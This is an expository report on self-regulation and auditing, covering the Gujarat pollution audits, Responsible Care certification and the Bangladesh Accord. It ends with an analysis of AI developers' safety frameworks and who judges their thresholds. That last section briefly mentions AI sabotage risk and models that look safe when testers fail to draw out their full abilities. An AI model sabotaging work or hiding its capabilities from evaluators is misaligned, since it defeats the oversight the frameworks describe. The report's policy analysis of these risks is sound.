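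The experiment also could not show what honest audits would achieve without a regulator to enforce the rules. In the year before it began, the regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants. If the reports went to a brand that did not act on them, the same changes to auditing might make the reports more accurate without making the factory cleaner.

Pollution is also unusually easy to check. Two teams can sample the same chimney and compare readings, but a second interviewer who asks about forced overtime may get a different answer if a manager has threatened the workers since the first interview. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledged that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

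The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a "straw-man", since anyone could have predicted that independent auditors would do better than auditors whom plants chose and paid. The objection is partly fair, because a better-run audit market would have fewer false reports to eliminate, so other industries should not expect an 80 percent reduction. But the old system had the same basic arrangement as much private certification, and it also had time limits and penalties that many private schemes might lack. It was also far from obvious how many readings were false or whether plants would respond by polluting less.

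### Who pays for social audits

Evidence from social audits helps answer some questions that the Gujarat package left open. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large audit company carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009, and at least 37 percent were at garment factories. On average, each audit recorded 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety.

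Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did. They recorded 4 percent fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Returning auditors may become friendly with managers, or keep looking for the same problems and miss new ones.

By contrast, teams recorded 0.14 more violations for each additional training course their best-trained member had completed, or about one more for every seven courses. A graduate degree made no detectable difference. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than all-female or mixed teams, perhaps partly because many garment workers are women and may speak more openly to other women.

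Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or location, cannot explain these results. The audit company said that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, and that buyers nearly always decided who paid. But neither choice was random, and if buyers tended to make suppliers pay once conditions had improved, the audits suppliers paid for would record fewer violations even if the auditors were equally strict.

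A bigger limitation is that nobody repeated the inspections. A team that records eight violations where another records six may be more thorough, or it may be citing trivial problems that the other team was right to ignore. The Gujarat results make leniency a plausible explanation for the lower counts when suppliers pay, but the audit data cannot confirm it.

The 8 percent difference looks small next to the Gujarat results. One reason may be that all the audits came from a single company. If suppliers who wanted an easy audit went to a more lenient competitor, those audits would not be in the data. The figure is therefore some evidence of how payment affects auditors within one company, but little evidence of what happens when factories can choose between companies.

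Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors and paying more attention to their training. Both seem sensible, but rotation is probably not enough. Gujarat's old system already made plants change audit firms after three years, but a plant could hire another lenient one. If buyers paid, auditors would not depend financially on the factory, although a buyer with a cheap supplier may not want to hear about violations either.

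### What regulators adopted

Gujarat introduced part of the new system across the state in 2015, after the High Court approved it. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and plants again pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. Payment by the plants should matter less when they can't choose their auditors or negotiate the fee.

The repeat measurements fared worse. J-PAL's announcement, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves instead of hiring academics to repeat the measurements on site. An official reading a report can spot a missing or implausible figure, but can't tell that a plant with a reported reading of 140 milligrams really emits 250.

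Later evidence on the reformed system is discouraging. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined audit reports from 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19. Some of the auditors' readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections or continuous monitors. The chapter does not give the size of the differences, and readings from different days can differ even when both are accurate. In addition, many of the sites were power stations, refineries and other large plants unlike those in the experiment.

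The national auditor complained mainly that most of the reports left out a site's total air pollution emissions and that the public could not see the reports. It concluded that the scheme's purpose was "defeated". It also found that the regulator was short of staff, since the state had abolished 223 of the regulator's posts in 2018 and 105 of the remaining 513 were vacant in 2021. Plants have less reason to clean up when the regulator has too few people to follow up on honest reports.

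Other states have done less. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to choose auditors at random and pay them itself, and to exempt medium-risk plants that submitted audits from routine inspections. But 3ie reports that Odisha had not changed its system by 2019, when plants still only had to certify their own compliance each year.

India's national government has since issued its own audit rules. India Briefing's *India’s Environment Audit Rules* (2026) describes the requirements for audits and for certifying and registering auditors. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the rules assign registered auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India also needs pooled fees, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits focused on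 the riskiest sites.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment elsewhere. Gujarat's own reform does not replicate it, because the reform left out the repeat measurements and applied to the whole state at once, so no similar plants remained under the old system for comparison.

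## The chemical industry's move from self-assessment to certification

Every plant in the Gujarat experiment was supposed to have an outside auditor, so the experiment did not test self-assessment. The closest available test of replacing self-assessment with certification is Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's environmental and safety programme. Its members graded themselves until 2005, when their trade association began requiring certificates from outside auditors. Researchers have found no clear evidence that the change reduced pollution or accidents, although they could have missed a modest effect.

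### How members graded themselves

The trade association now called the American Chemistry Council adopted Responsible Care in 1988. Four years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the industry wanted to regain public trust and head off stricter laws. Every member of the association had to join the programme and follow its codes of management practice. The code on pollution called for "ongoing reductions" in releases to air, water and land.

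Each year, members sent the association an assessment of their own progress, signed by the chief executive. The association did not penalise poor performance, and by 2000 it had never expelled a member for breaking the rules. In 1996 it added reviews by people from other chemical companies, but the reviewers did not look for violations or measure emissions.

Members also had to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about these policies. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

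### Pollution under self-assessment

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* compares members' plants with other US chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. It weights pollution by toxicity, so a kilogram of a more poisonous chemical counts for more. In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

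Companies chose whether to join, so the researchers had to separate the effect of membership from the effect of the kind of company that joins. One of their methods looked at conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, but the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change how much that plant pollutes. If plants that became members for such reasons polluted more than similar non-members, membership is the likelier cause. The method would fail if Dow copied cleaner equipment from New Jersey to Louisiana. The researchers' statistical checks found no sign of such a problem but cannot rule it out.

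An earlier version of the paper, which covered 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Together, the two versions are therefore better evidence that the self-assessed programme failed to cut pollution than that it made pollution worse.

In the earlier version, the apparent increase was several times larger before the researchers corrected for companies' choice to join. This suggests that companies that struggled to cut pollution were more likely to join. In China, by contrast, the better employers had obtained SA8000 certificates.

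Dirtier plants did better under the programme than cleaner ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members. But pollution per employee fell significantly at only about 1 percent of members' plants, and roughly a third of the yearly observations for members showed a significant increase. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that some companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution, but did not test this.

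Membership could benefit even a company that polluted as much as before. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme.

### Comparing changes in two groups

The association announced mandatory certification in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so following its codes no longer set members apart. Under the new rules, accredited audit firms inspect a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Companies had until the end of 2007 to get their first certificate and must renew it every three years.

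Comparing members' emissions before and after 2005 would give certification the credit for new technology, new laws and any fall in production. Researchers therefore compare the change at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. It needs four numbers, here invented:

| Average emissions (tonnes a year) | Before | After | Change |
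|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Non-members | 50 | 40 | −10 |

Whether the comparison is biased depends on how members' emissions would have changed without certification, not on their higher starting emissions alone. Members cut their emissions by 20 tonnes and non-members by 10, but both cuts were 20 percent. If members would have cut 10 tonnes without certification, as non-members did, certification prevented another 10 tonnes of emissions. If they would have cut 20 percent anyway, certification had no effect. The percentage comparison is usually more believable when one group's plants are much bigger, because a big plant can cut more tonnes with the same effort.

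### Emissions after certification

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this method to 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions, and this result held in a variety of models. They also corrected for companies' choice to join.

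"No effect" here means that members' emissions changed about as much as non-members' did after 2005. If membership had made plants 15.9 percent dirtier than their peers under self-assessment in the 1990s, certification did not detectably close that gap.

In a preliminary draft of the study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), which covers 935 plants, the comparison between members and non-members depends on whether emission cuts are measured in pounds or percentages. Average yearly air emissions fell from about 190,000 to 120,000 pounds at members' plants, and from 98,000 to 80,000 pounds at the others. The drop in pounds was significantly larger for members, but a few very large plants dominate these averages. When the researchers used logarithms, which give each plant's percentage change equal weight, emissions fell by about 46 percent at members' plants and 50 percent at the others.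 Some of the largest members may therefore have made unusually big cuts, while the typical member did no better than a non-member.

The draft also reports that members' emissions fell relative to non-members' in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because the new management systems took time to work. However, those years followed a severe recession, which could have caused the same pattern if it cut members' production more than non-members'.

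Two features of the draft's data could hide a real benefit of certification. The draft counts every member as certified from 2005, although some companies may not have had a certificate until 2007. The emissions figures also come from the plants' own reports to the government, so if certification led members to measure more carefully, their reported emissions could have stayed level while their true emissions fell.

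Another feature of the study probably biases its results in favour of certification. The researchers left out plants that moved in or out of the programme, and counted companies as members only if they obtained certificates in both of the first two rounds. The certified group therefore excludes any company that quit because it expected to fail the audit.

### Accidents

Self-assessment seems to have worked better for safety than for pollution, at least at first. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that joining the programme reduced members' accidents. Companies set up the programme in response to Bhopal, so managers may have given safety priority. Companies also had more to gain from preventing accidents than from cutting pollution, because an explosion damages their own plants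 while air pollution mostly harms other people.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared members and non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. In an appendix, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) also report no significant effect on injuries or hospitalisations.

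These results are weak evidence that certification made no difference, because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 draft by Li and colleagues covered 1,460 facilities over 16 years but only 150 accidents, 55 of them at members' plants. Members had no accidents in 2004, seven in 2006 and none in 2009. On average, a member's plant had a 0.8 percent chance of an accident each year. The draft's estimates are compatible with certification cutting that chance by 0.4 percentage points or raising it by 0.6. Certification could therefore have halved the number of accidents at members' plants without the researchers detecting it.

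### Why certification may have changed so little

A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the emissions result. The 2013 draft's estimates are compatible with anything from a 12 percent cut to a 26 percent increase at the typical plant. Certification could have produced a useful reduction that the researchers missed, but probably not one as large as the 28 percent J-PAL reports for Gujarat.

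The content of the certificate probably matters more. Responsible Care auditors certify a management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to set goals, assign responsibility, measure results and correct problems. An outcome certificate would require a particular result, such as emissions below a fixed level. Some AI developers also hold management-system certificates.

Suppose a plant emits 100 tonnes of solvent a year and sets itself a target of 95. It measures its emissions every month, ends the year at 102, records the reasons and writes a new plan. An auditor checking the management system could find that it had worked as intended, because the managers noticed the missed target and responded. If the standard instead required emissions of no more than 95 tonnes, the auditor would refuse the certificate. The association expects companies to demonstrate progress, but its standard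 does not set an emissions level they must meet.

However, other management-system certificates may have reduced pollution. The association modelled its own certification on ISO 14001, and Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies in which facilities certified to that standard cut emissions more than uncertified ones. A third study found no such link. The better results may be a selection effect, since companies usually choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified.

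Weak penalties are also a plausible explanation. Outside auditors could give the association better evidence against a member, but that would change little if companies did not believe the association would expel them. The emissions and accident studies also did not test whether the auditors were honest. In Gujarat, auditors' honesty depended heavily on the terms of their employment.

The 2014 accident draft contains some evidence that government fines reduced accidents where certification did not. For every $10,000 in fines from the federal workplace-safety regulator, a facility's chance of an accident was about 0.3 percentage points lower the following year. The fines' effect may be smaller than this, though. An accident often leads to an inspection and a fine, and because accidents are rare, a facility that has just had one is unlikely to have another the next year anyway.

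Finally, certification may have added little because most of what Responsible Care originally asked for was already law by 2002, and non-members had to obey the same laws. An outside check on those practices might have achieved more in 1988, when few of them were compulsory. The available studies cannot separate this explanation from weak penalties or the focus on management systems, because all three applied to members at the same time.

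### The industry's current figures

The association still presents Responsible Care as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* lists these reductions since 2017:

| Measure | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Energy intensity | 5% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | 14% |
| Sulphur oxide intensity | 39% |
| Nitrogen oxide intensity | 15% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6% |

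It adds that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities undergo third-party audits. The first four figures measure intensity, normally the amount per unit of output, so the totals could still have risen.

The association does not compare any of these figures with results at non-members. Without that comparison, readers can learn little from them about what the programme achieved, since emissions at the typical non-member also fell by about half, according to the 2013 draft. The association could make the comparison for hazardous air pollutants, because member and non-member plants report their toxic emissions to the same public government inventory.

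## The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety

The Bangladesh Accord, a contract between clothing brands and unions, had more force than Responsible Care because it obliged brands to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. Factories have since corrected most of the hazards that the Accord's engineers found, though often years late. The best evidence on cause and effect comes from a rival scheme run by brands alone, which let an economist run a randomized trial of part of its work.

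### What auditors had checked at Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in the Dhaka area that housed five garment factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013, killing 1,134 people. Cracks had been visible in the walls the day before. Workers raised the alarm but were told the building was safe, according to *Thirteen years on*, an account by IndustriALL, one of the global union federations that later negotiated the Accord.

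A few months earlier, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland had carried out a social audit of Phantom Apparel, one of the five factories. TÜV Rheinland later said it had used an industry association's audit procedures, which did not cover fire and building safety (Human Rights Watch, 2018). But Clean Clothes Campaign says the audit report described the building as being of "good construction quality". If so, a buyer could reasonably have assumed that someone had checked the structure. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* adds that the auditors failed to report child labour, which a social audit is supposed to detect.

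Bureau Veritas had also inspected the site for the Canadian retailer Loblaws, which ordered only basic social audits. An Ontario appeal court held that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty of care because it had not undertaken to inspect the building's structure, Apparel Insider reported.

Nobody had asked these auditors to check whether the building was structurally sound, so more honest auditing, as in the Gujarat experiment, would not have been enough.

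### How the Accord worked

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract that about 40 brands signed with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the number of brands had grown to 220, according to *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by the International Accord, which now oversees the programme.

The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. A committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not also work for a brand, union or factory. The committee had three union representatives, three company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. It could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence that the inspector had been incompetent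 or committed misconduct. By contrast, a factory that wants an SA8000 certificate picks its own certifier.

The inspector's engineers checked fire, electrical and structural safety. The inspector had to write a report within two weeks and publish it within six, along with any repair plan. Certifiers usually keep their reports confidential, but under the Accord anyone could look up a factory and see which repairs were late.

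The brands then had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory closed for renovation, it had to keep paying its workers for up to six months. Workers could also refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe.

Brands also had to negotiate prices and other terms that made repairs affordable for their main suppliers, or help in another way, such as lending money or paying for the work. They agreed to order at least as much from these suppliers as before for two years, as long as this was commercially viable. These commitments addressed a problem that O'Rourke and Lollo later found with the Higg Index, which was that factories had little financial reason to improve.

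If a factory still refused to take part, its Accord customers had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. When a certifier withdraws a certificate, each buyer can decide whether to keep ordering. The Accord bound some 200 brands to the same rule, so a factory that kept refusing would lose all its customers among them.

Workers could complain to the inspector confidentially. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) reports that they had made 571 complaints by March 2018, of which 414 fell within the Accord's remit. In one case, a factory dismissed a worker for taking part in its safety committee. The Accord investigated and made the factory take the worker back.

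The unions could also take a brand to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The families of the Ali Enterprises victims had no comparable contract with RINA. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to get factories repaired on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The tribunal ruled that it could hear the cases, but both brands settled before it decided whether they had broken the contract. One agreed to pay $2.3 million in a dispute over 150 supplier factories, or about $15,000 per factory.

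### What factories repaired

By March 2018, engineers had found 131,953 hazards at the 1,621 factories then in the programme and had verified the repair of 97,235 (74 percent). When the programme began, 97 percent of factories had lockable or collapsible gates that could trap workers in a fire. Nearly all had fixed the problem by 2018. Engineers had also found 50 buildings so weak that workers needed to leave them temporarily, and brands had stopped doing business with 96 factories that failed to make repairs.

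Progress was much slower than planned. Anner reports that almost five years after Rana Plaza, 1,247 factories were behind their original schedules and 823 still lacked adequate fire alarms.

The International Accord reports 76,804 inspections and 297,126 safety findings as of September 2026. The RMG Sustainability Council, the local body that now carries out the inspections, reports 156,325 fire, electrical and structural findings at 1,773 factories as of June 2026 in its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council's total may be smaller because it leaves out boilers, and perhaps also factories that have left the programme.

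The council had verified repairs for 81 percent of its findings. This is only 7 percentage points more than in 2018, but new factories keep joining and engineers keep finding new hazards. The percentage also doesn't show how many factories have finished their repairs. The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy* reported in 2026 that only 665 of about 1,800 factories had repaired everything found in their first inspections.

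The remaining repairs included some of the most important. Engineers had verified only a little over half of the required work on fire alarms and on fire-suppression systems such as sprinklers. A factory that has fixed 19 of 20 hazards has a repair rate of 95 percent even if the remaining hazard is a missing alarm system.

The repair rate for boilers, which the programme began to cover later, depends heavily on who counts the repairs. The council had verified only 13 percent of boiler repairs by June 2026, but the figure rises to 73 percent if it includes repairs that factories said were ready for checking. Regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, so the gap doesn't show that factories exaggerated. But until engineers visit, a buyer has to rely on the factory's own account of most of the work. The council acted faster on the most dangerous boilers. Of 641 with critical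 defects, it had verified repairs to 51 percent, while 36 percent were out of use awaiting repair and 13 percent had been permanently closed.

None of these figures has a comparison group. After Rana Plaza, factories also faced new laws, government inspections and pressure from customers outside the Accord, so some would have made repairs anyway. Still, the link between the programme and the repairs is much clearer than for the Higg Index. When an engineer recorded a missing fire door, a brand had to demand a new one by a set date, and an engineer came back to check it.

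Some of the improvement may also be a selection effect. The number of Accord factories in multi-purpose buildings, such as Rana Plaza, fell from 155 in 2014 to 79 in 2018. Workers who moved to purpose-built factories probably became safer. But a factory that loses its Accord customers can still sell to other buyers, and its hazards then disappear from the Accord's figures without anyone fixing them.

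The Accord did not stop buyers from pushing for lower prices. Anner surveyed 223 Bangladeshi suppliers and found that their average price per item fell from $5.03 in 2011 to $4.64 in 2016. The survey was not limited to Accord suppliers, so it does not show that signatories broke their contractual promise to make repairs affordable, though the falling prices seem to conflict with that promise.

Anner also reports that real wages fell by 6.47 percent after the minimum wage rose in December 2013, but this figure comes from converting the same minimum wage into dollars at two exchange rates. It measures the fall of Bangladesh's currency, not what workers could buy with their pay, and it does not show whether the Accord affected wages.

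### The Alliance and a randomised trial

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it gave unions a role and exposed companies to binding arbitration. Gap had already rejected a similar agreement in 2012 and kept its own monitoring, according to Clean Clothes Campaign. In 2013 Gap, Walmart, Target and others formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which grew to 29 companies with 600 to 700 supplier factories.

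The Alliance also inspected buildings and required repairs, and a factory that failed to comply lost the business of every member. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years. Accord brands had cut off 96 by March 2018, although the Accord covered more than twice as many factories. The Alliance may have been stricter, had worse suppliers or given them less help, but its suspensions show that brands can punish factories without a union contract. The contract matters more when a brand would rather not punish a cheap supplier, because the unions can then take the brand to arbitration.

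*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) tested how the Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law that requires factories to have safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Many factories had a committee that did little. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. A lottery put 41 factories into the enforcement programme immediately, while the other 43 waited until the study was over.

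In the first group, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and approved a plan of meetings, risk assessments and other activities. It then monitored the committee closely for six months and warned that repeated failure to provide evidence could lead to suspension. Researchers visited all the factories before the programme, after about five months, and after nine or ten months.

At the second visit, committees in the programme were more active than those in the comparison group. Compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher, and an index of physical safety and awareness was 0.16 higher, both small effects. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16 percent. Official records showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor, perhaps because workers had become more willing to report them.

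Boudreau found no evidence that the programme reduced wages or employment. Any fall in labour productivity was probably no more than about 3 percent. At the third visit, the gain in compliance remained, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

Most of the improvement came from factories that were already well managed. Poorly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs in the short run, possibly because the programme had raised expectations that managers failed to meet. A threat may therefore achieve little at a factory whose managers don't know how to respond to it.

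Boudreau (2021), in an earlier version of *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, uses a model to explain why factories might do the paperwork and neglect safety. Buyers can easily see whether a factory has a list of committee members, but must make an effort to learn whether the committee assesses risks. In the model, the share of safety work a manager does equals the buyers' monitoring effort (from 0 to 1) times the penalty, divided by the cost of the work, capped at 100 percent. For paperwork, the share is just the penalty divided by the cost.

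In this example with invented numbers, the cost is 20 for paperwork and 100 for safety work:

| Monitoring effort | Penalty | Paperwork done | Safety work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

With a penalty of 80, even very close monitoring cannot get the manager to do more than 80 percent of the safety work. In the trial, closer monitoring led factories to do more of the costly activities, such as risk assessments, but not all of them, which is consistent with a real but limited penalty. Boudreau also cites Amengual and Distelhorst's study of Gap's suppliers, which found that a failing audit grade improved compliance only when it came with a threat of fewer orders.

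The trial is strong evidence about the effect of extra enforcement for safety committees, but not about the effect of the Alliance as a whole, because the comparison factories also had to repair their buildings or face suspension. It could not show whether the training, the monitoring or the threat of penalties mattered most. It also cannot show whether stronger committees prevent deaths, because no worker died in an accident at any of the 84 factories during the study. The Alliance was one of several funders but had no right to review or block the paper.

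### The dispute over coverage

In December 2015, New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that neither the Accord nor the Alliance covered most garment workers. It counted 7,165 export factories with 5.1 million workers and estimated that the two programmes together covered only 27 percent of the factories and 45 percent of the workers. If these estimates were right, the industry was spending heavily on safety for a minority of workers while the rest remained in danger.

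*The Bulk of the Iceberg* (Anner and Bair, 2016) found serious errors in the centre's data. Its list of current factories included duplicates, closed factories and the five destroyed at Rana Plaza. A data-entry mistake had added 335,000 workers. The centre's own researchers searched two districts on foot and found only 140 of the 377 factories listed there. The centre had also failed to recognise more than 300 factories as suppliers to Accord or Alliance brands.

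After correcting for this last error, Anner and Bair counted 2.75 million covered workers, which is 54 percent even if the centre's total of 5.1 million is used. They preferred a total of 3.85 million, the midpoint of outside estimates that ranged from 3.5 million to 4.2 million, which gives 71 percent. The lowest estimate would give 79 percent and the highest 65 percent. Including factories that the government had inspected with the ILO's help raised their figure to 89 percent.

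Anner and Bair's numbers are more convincing, but the centre was right that there was a gap in coverage. In the same two districts, its researchers found 153 small factories that did some export work without the usual licence. They had an average of 55 workers, so about 7,000 such factories would employ only a tenth as many people as Anner and Bair's total. These factories are a small part of the industry, but their workers may face some of the worst conditions, and a brand can't send an engineer to a subcontractor it doesn't know it is using. The Financial Express reports that 800 to 1,000 factories outside the two main trade associations were never inspected under any of the three programmes.

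Coverage also does not guarantee safety. Matrix Sweaters, which had 6,000 workers and supplied brands in both the Accord and the Alliance, caught fire in February 2016. The Alliance had inspected the factory in May 2014 and ordered it to install fire doors and adequate exits within six months, but it missed the deadline.

### Owners' objections and the local council

Factory owners complain mainly about cost and delay. Mohammad Hatem, who heads the knitwear manufacturers' association, told The Financial Express that factories wait months for a follow-up visit and that inspectors add new demands even after five audits. He said his own factory had to install sprinklers because it is 77 feet high, two feet over the limit for buildings without them. He had spent $96,000 on a pump that inspectors still had not approved, he said. He also said one large manufacturer had received no orders from a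 buyer for more than a year because its audits were incomplete.

The delays are a serious problem, because a factory that has paid for a repair can lose business while it waits for an engineer. The complaint about new demands is weaker, because a factory can become more dangerous when it adds machines or blocks an exit. Follow-up inspections produced 39 percent of the council's findings up to June 2026. Hatem said the council's board had recently barred inspectors from adding findings after three inspections. The rule would give owners more certainty but could leave later hazards off the record.

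The Accord also raised a question of sovereignty, since foreign brands and unions were deciding which Bangladeshi factories could supply much of the European market. Factory owners challenged the Accord in court. However, its recommendations to evacuate a building went to a government review panel, which could overturn them if the government's representative, a Bangladeshi engineering university and engineers from both the Accord and the Alliance all agreed.

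The 2018 Accord was meant to hand its work over to a credible national regulator. Instead, in June 2020 its staff and inspections in Bangladesh moved to the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, a private body. Brands, factory owners and unions each have six seats on its board, and brands and owners split its running costs equally.

The transfer gave Bangladeshi owners more say over the programme but made the inspectors less independent of the factories. Under the 2013 contract, owners had only an advisory role and the brands paid for inspections. Hatem now sits on the council's board while his factory waits for the council to confirm that its repairs are complete. Owners cannot outvote the brands and unions together. The public can still look up each factory's progress, so the council remains more open than most certifiers.

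In September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed, the most for any version of the agreement. The Accord now also covers Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises factory burned. The current agreement took effect in November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three. But in April 2026 IndustriALL described it as running until the end of the year. IndustriALL expects to renegotiate the terms and wants to extend them to more factories and more kinds of complaint.

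## AI developers' safety frameworks as self-assessment

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, can rewrite them, and judge whether they have met them. A Bangladeshi factory owner could dispute an Accord engineer's findings, but could not change the safety standard or declare that the factory had met it.

### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar safety frameworks. For each dangerous capability, the developer sets a threshold at which a model needs extra safeguards. The usual safeguards are software that blocks dangerous answers, checks on who is using the model, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

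Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and in December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current one. The policy covers four dangers: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on, and the automation of research. For each, Anthropic sets out its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, which are often much stricter. For example, if a model could replace the few experts able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to keep out even well-funded attackers. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

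OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. OpenAI published a second framework in May 2026 to cover its legal duties, but said the older one remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

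Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, so the two companies disagree even about which risks a framework should cover. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the latest version as an improvement but criticizes its thin governance section and limited accountability to outsiders.

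The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 covered accountability and how the company would update the framework. Nine covered how often the company would test its models, and eight covered the conditions for halting development. Only seven covered how testers should draw out a model's full abilities, which matters because a model can look safe if testers do not try hard enough. These counts show only how many frameworks cover each topic, so a vague sentence may count as much as a detailed procedure.

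### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a developer decides for itself. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers arrive quickly. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

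In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

To cross Anthropic's threshold, the pace of progress must be double both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain would otherwise have taken two years. But research is moving no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It clarified this in July 2026, arguing that a steady pace is not a sign of runaway acceleration.

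The table compares who does what under this threshold and under the Higg FEM.

| Task | Anthropic's threshold | Higg FEM |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule | Anthropic | Cascale |
| Gather the evidence | Anthropic's own experts | The factory |
| Judge the result | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A fixed scoring formula |
| Check the result | Outside reviewers, in some cases | A verifier, if the factory wants one, at Level 1 only |
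| Change the rule | Anthropic's board, on a proposal from the same two people | Cascale, for every factory at once |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, before changing the policy, but does not need its consent. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if a model has crossed the relevant threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and people inside the company or the trust judge whether the omissions are important.

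In both systems, the people who know the most gather the evidence, and they usually gain from a favourable result. A practical reason to let AI developers also write the rules is that nobody has yet seen the event this threshold describes. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and an industry body might have written a worse definition and taken longer to fix it.

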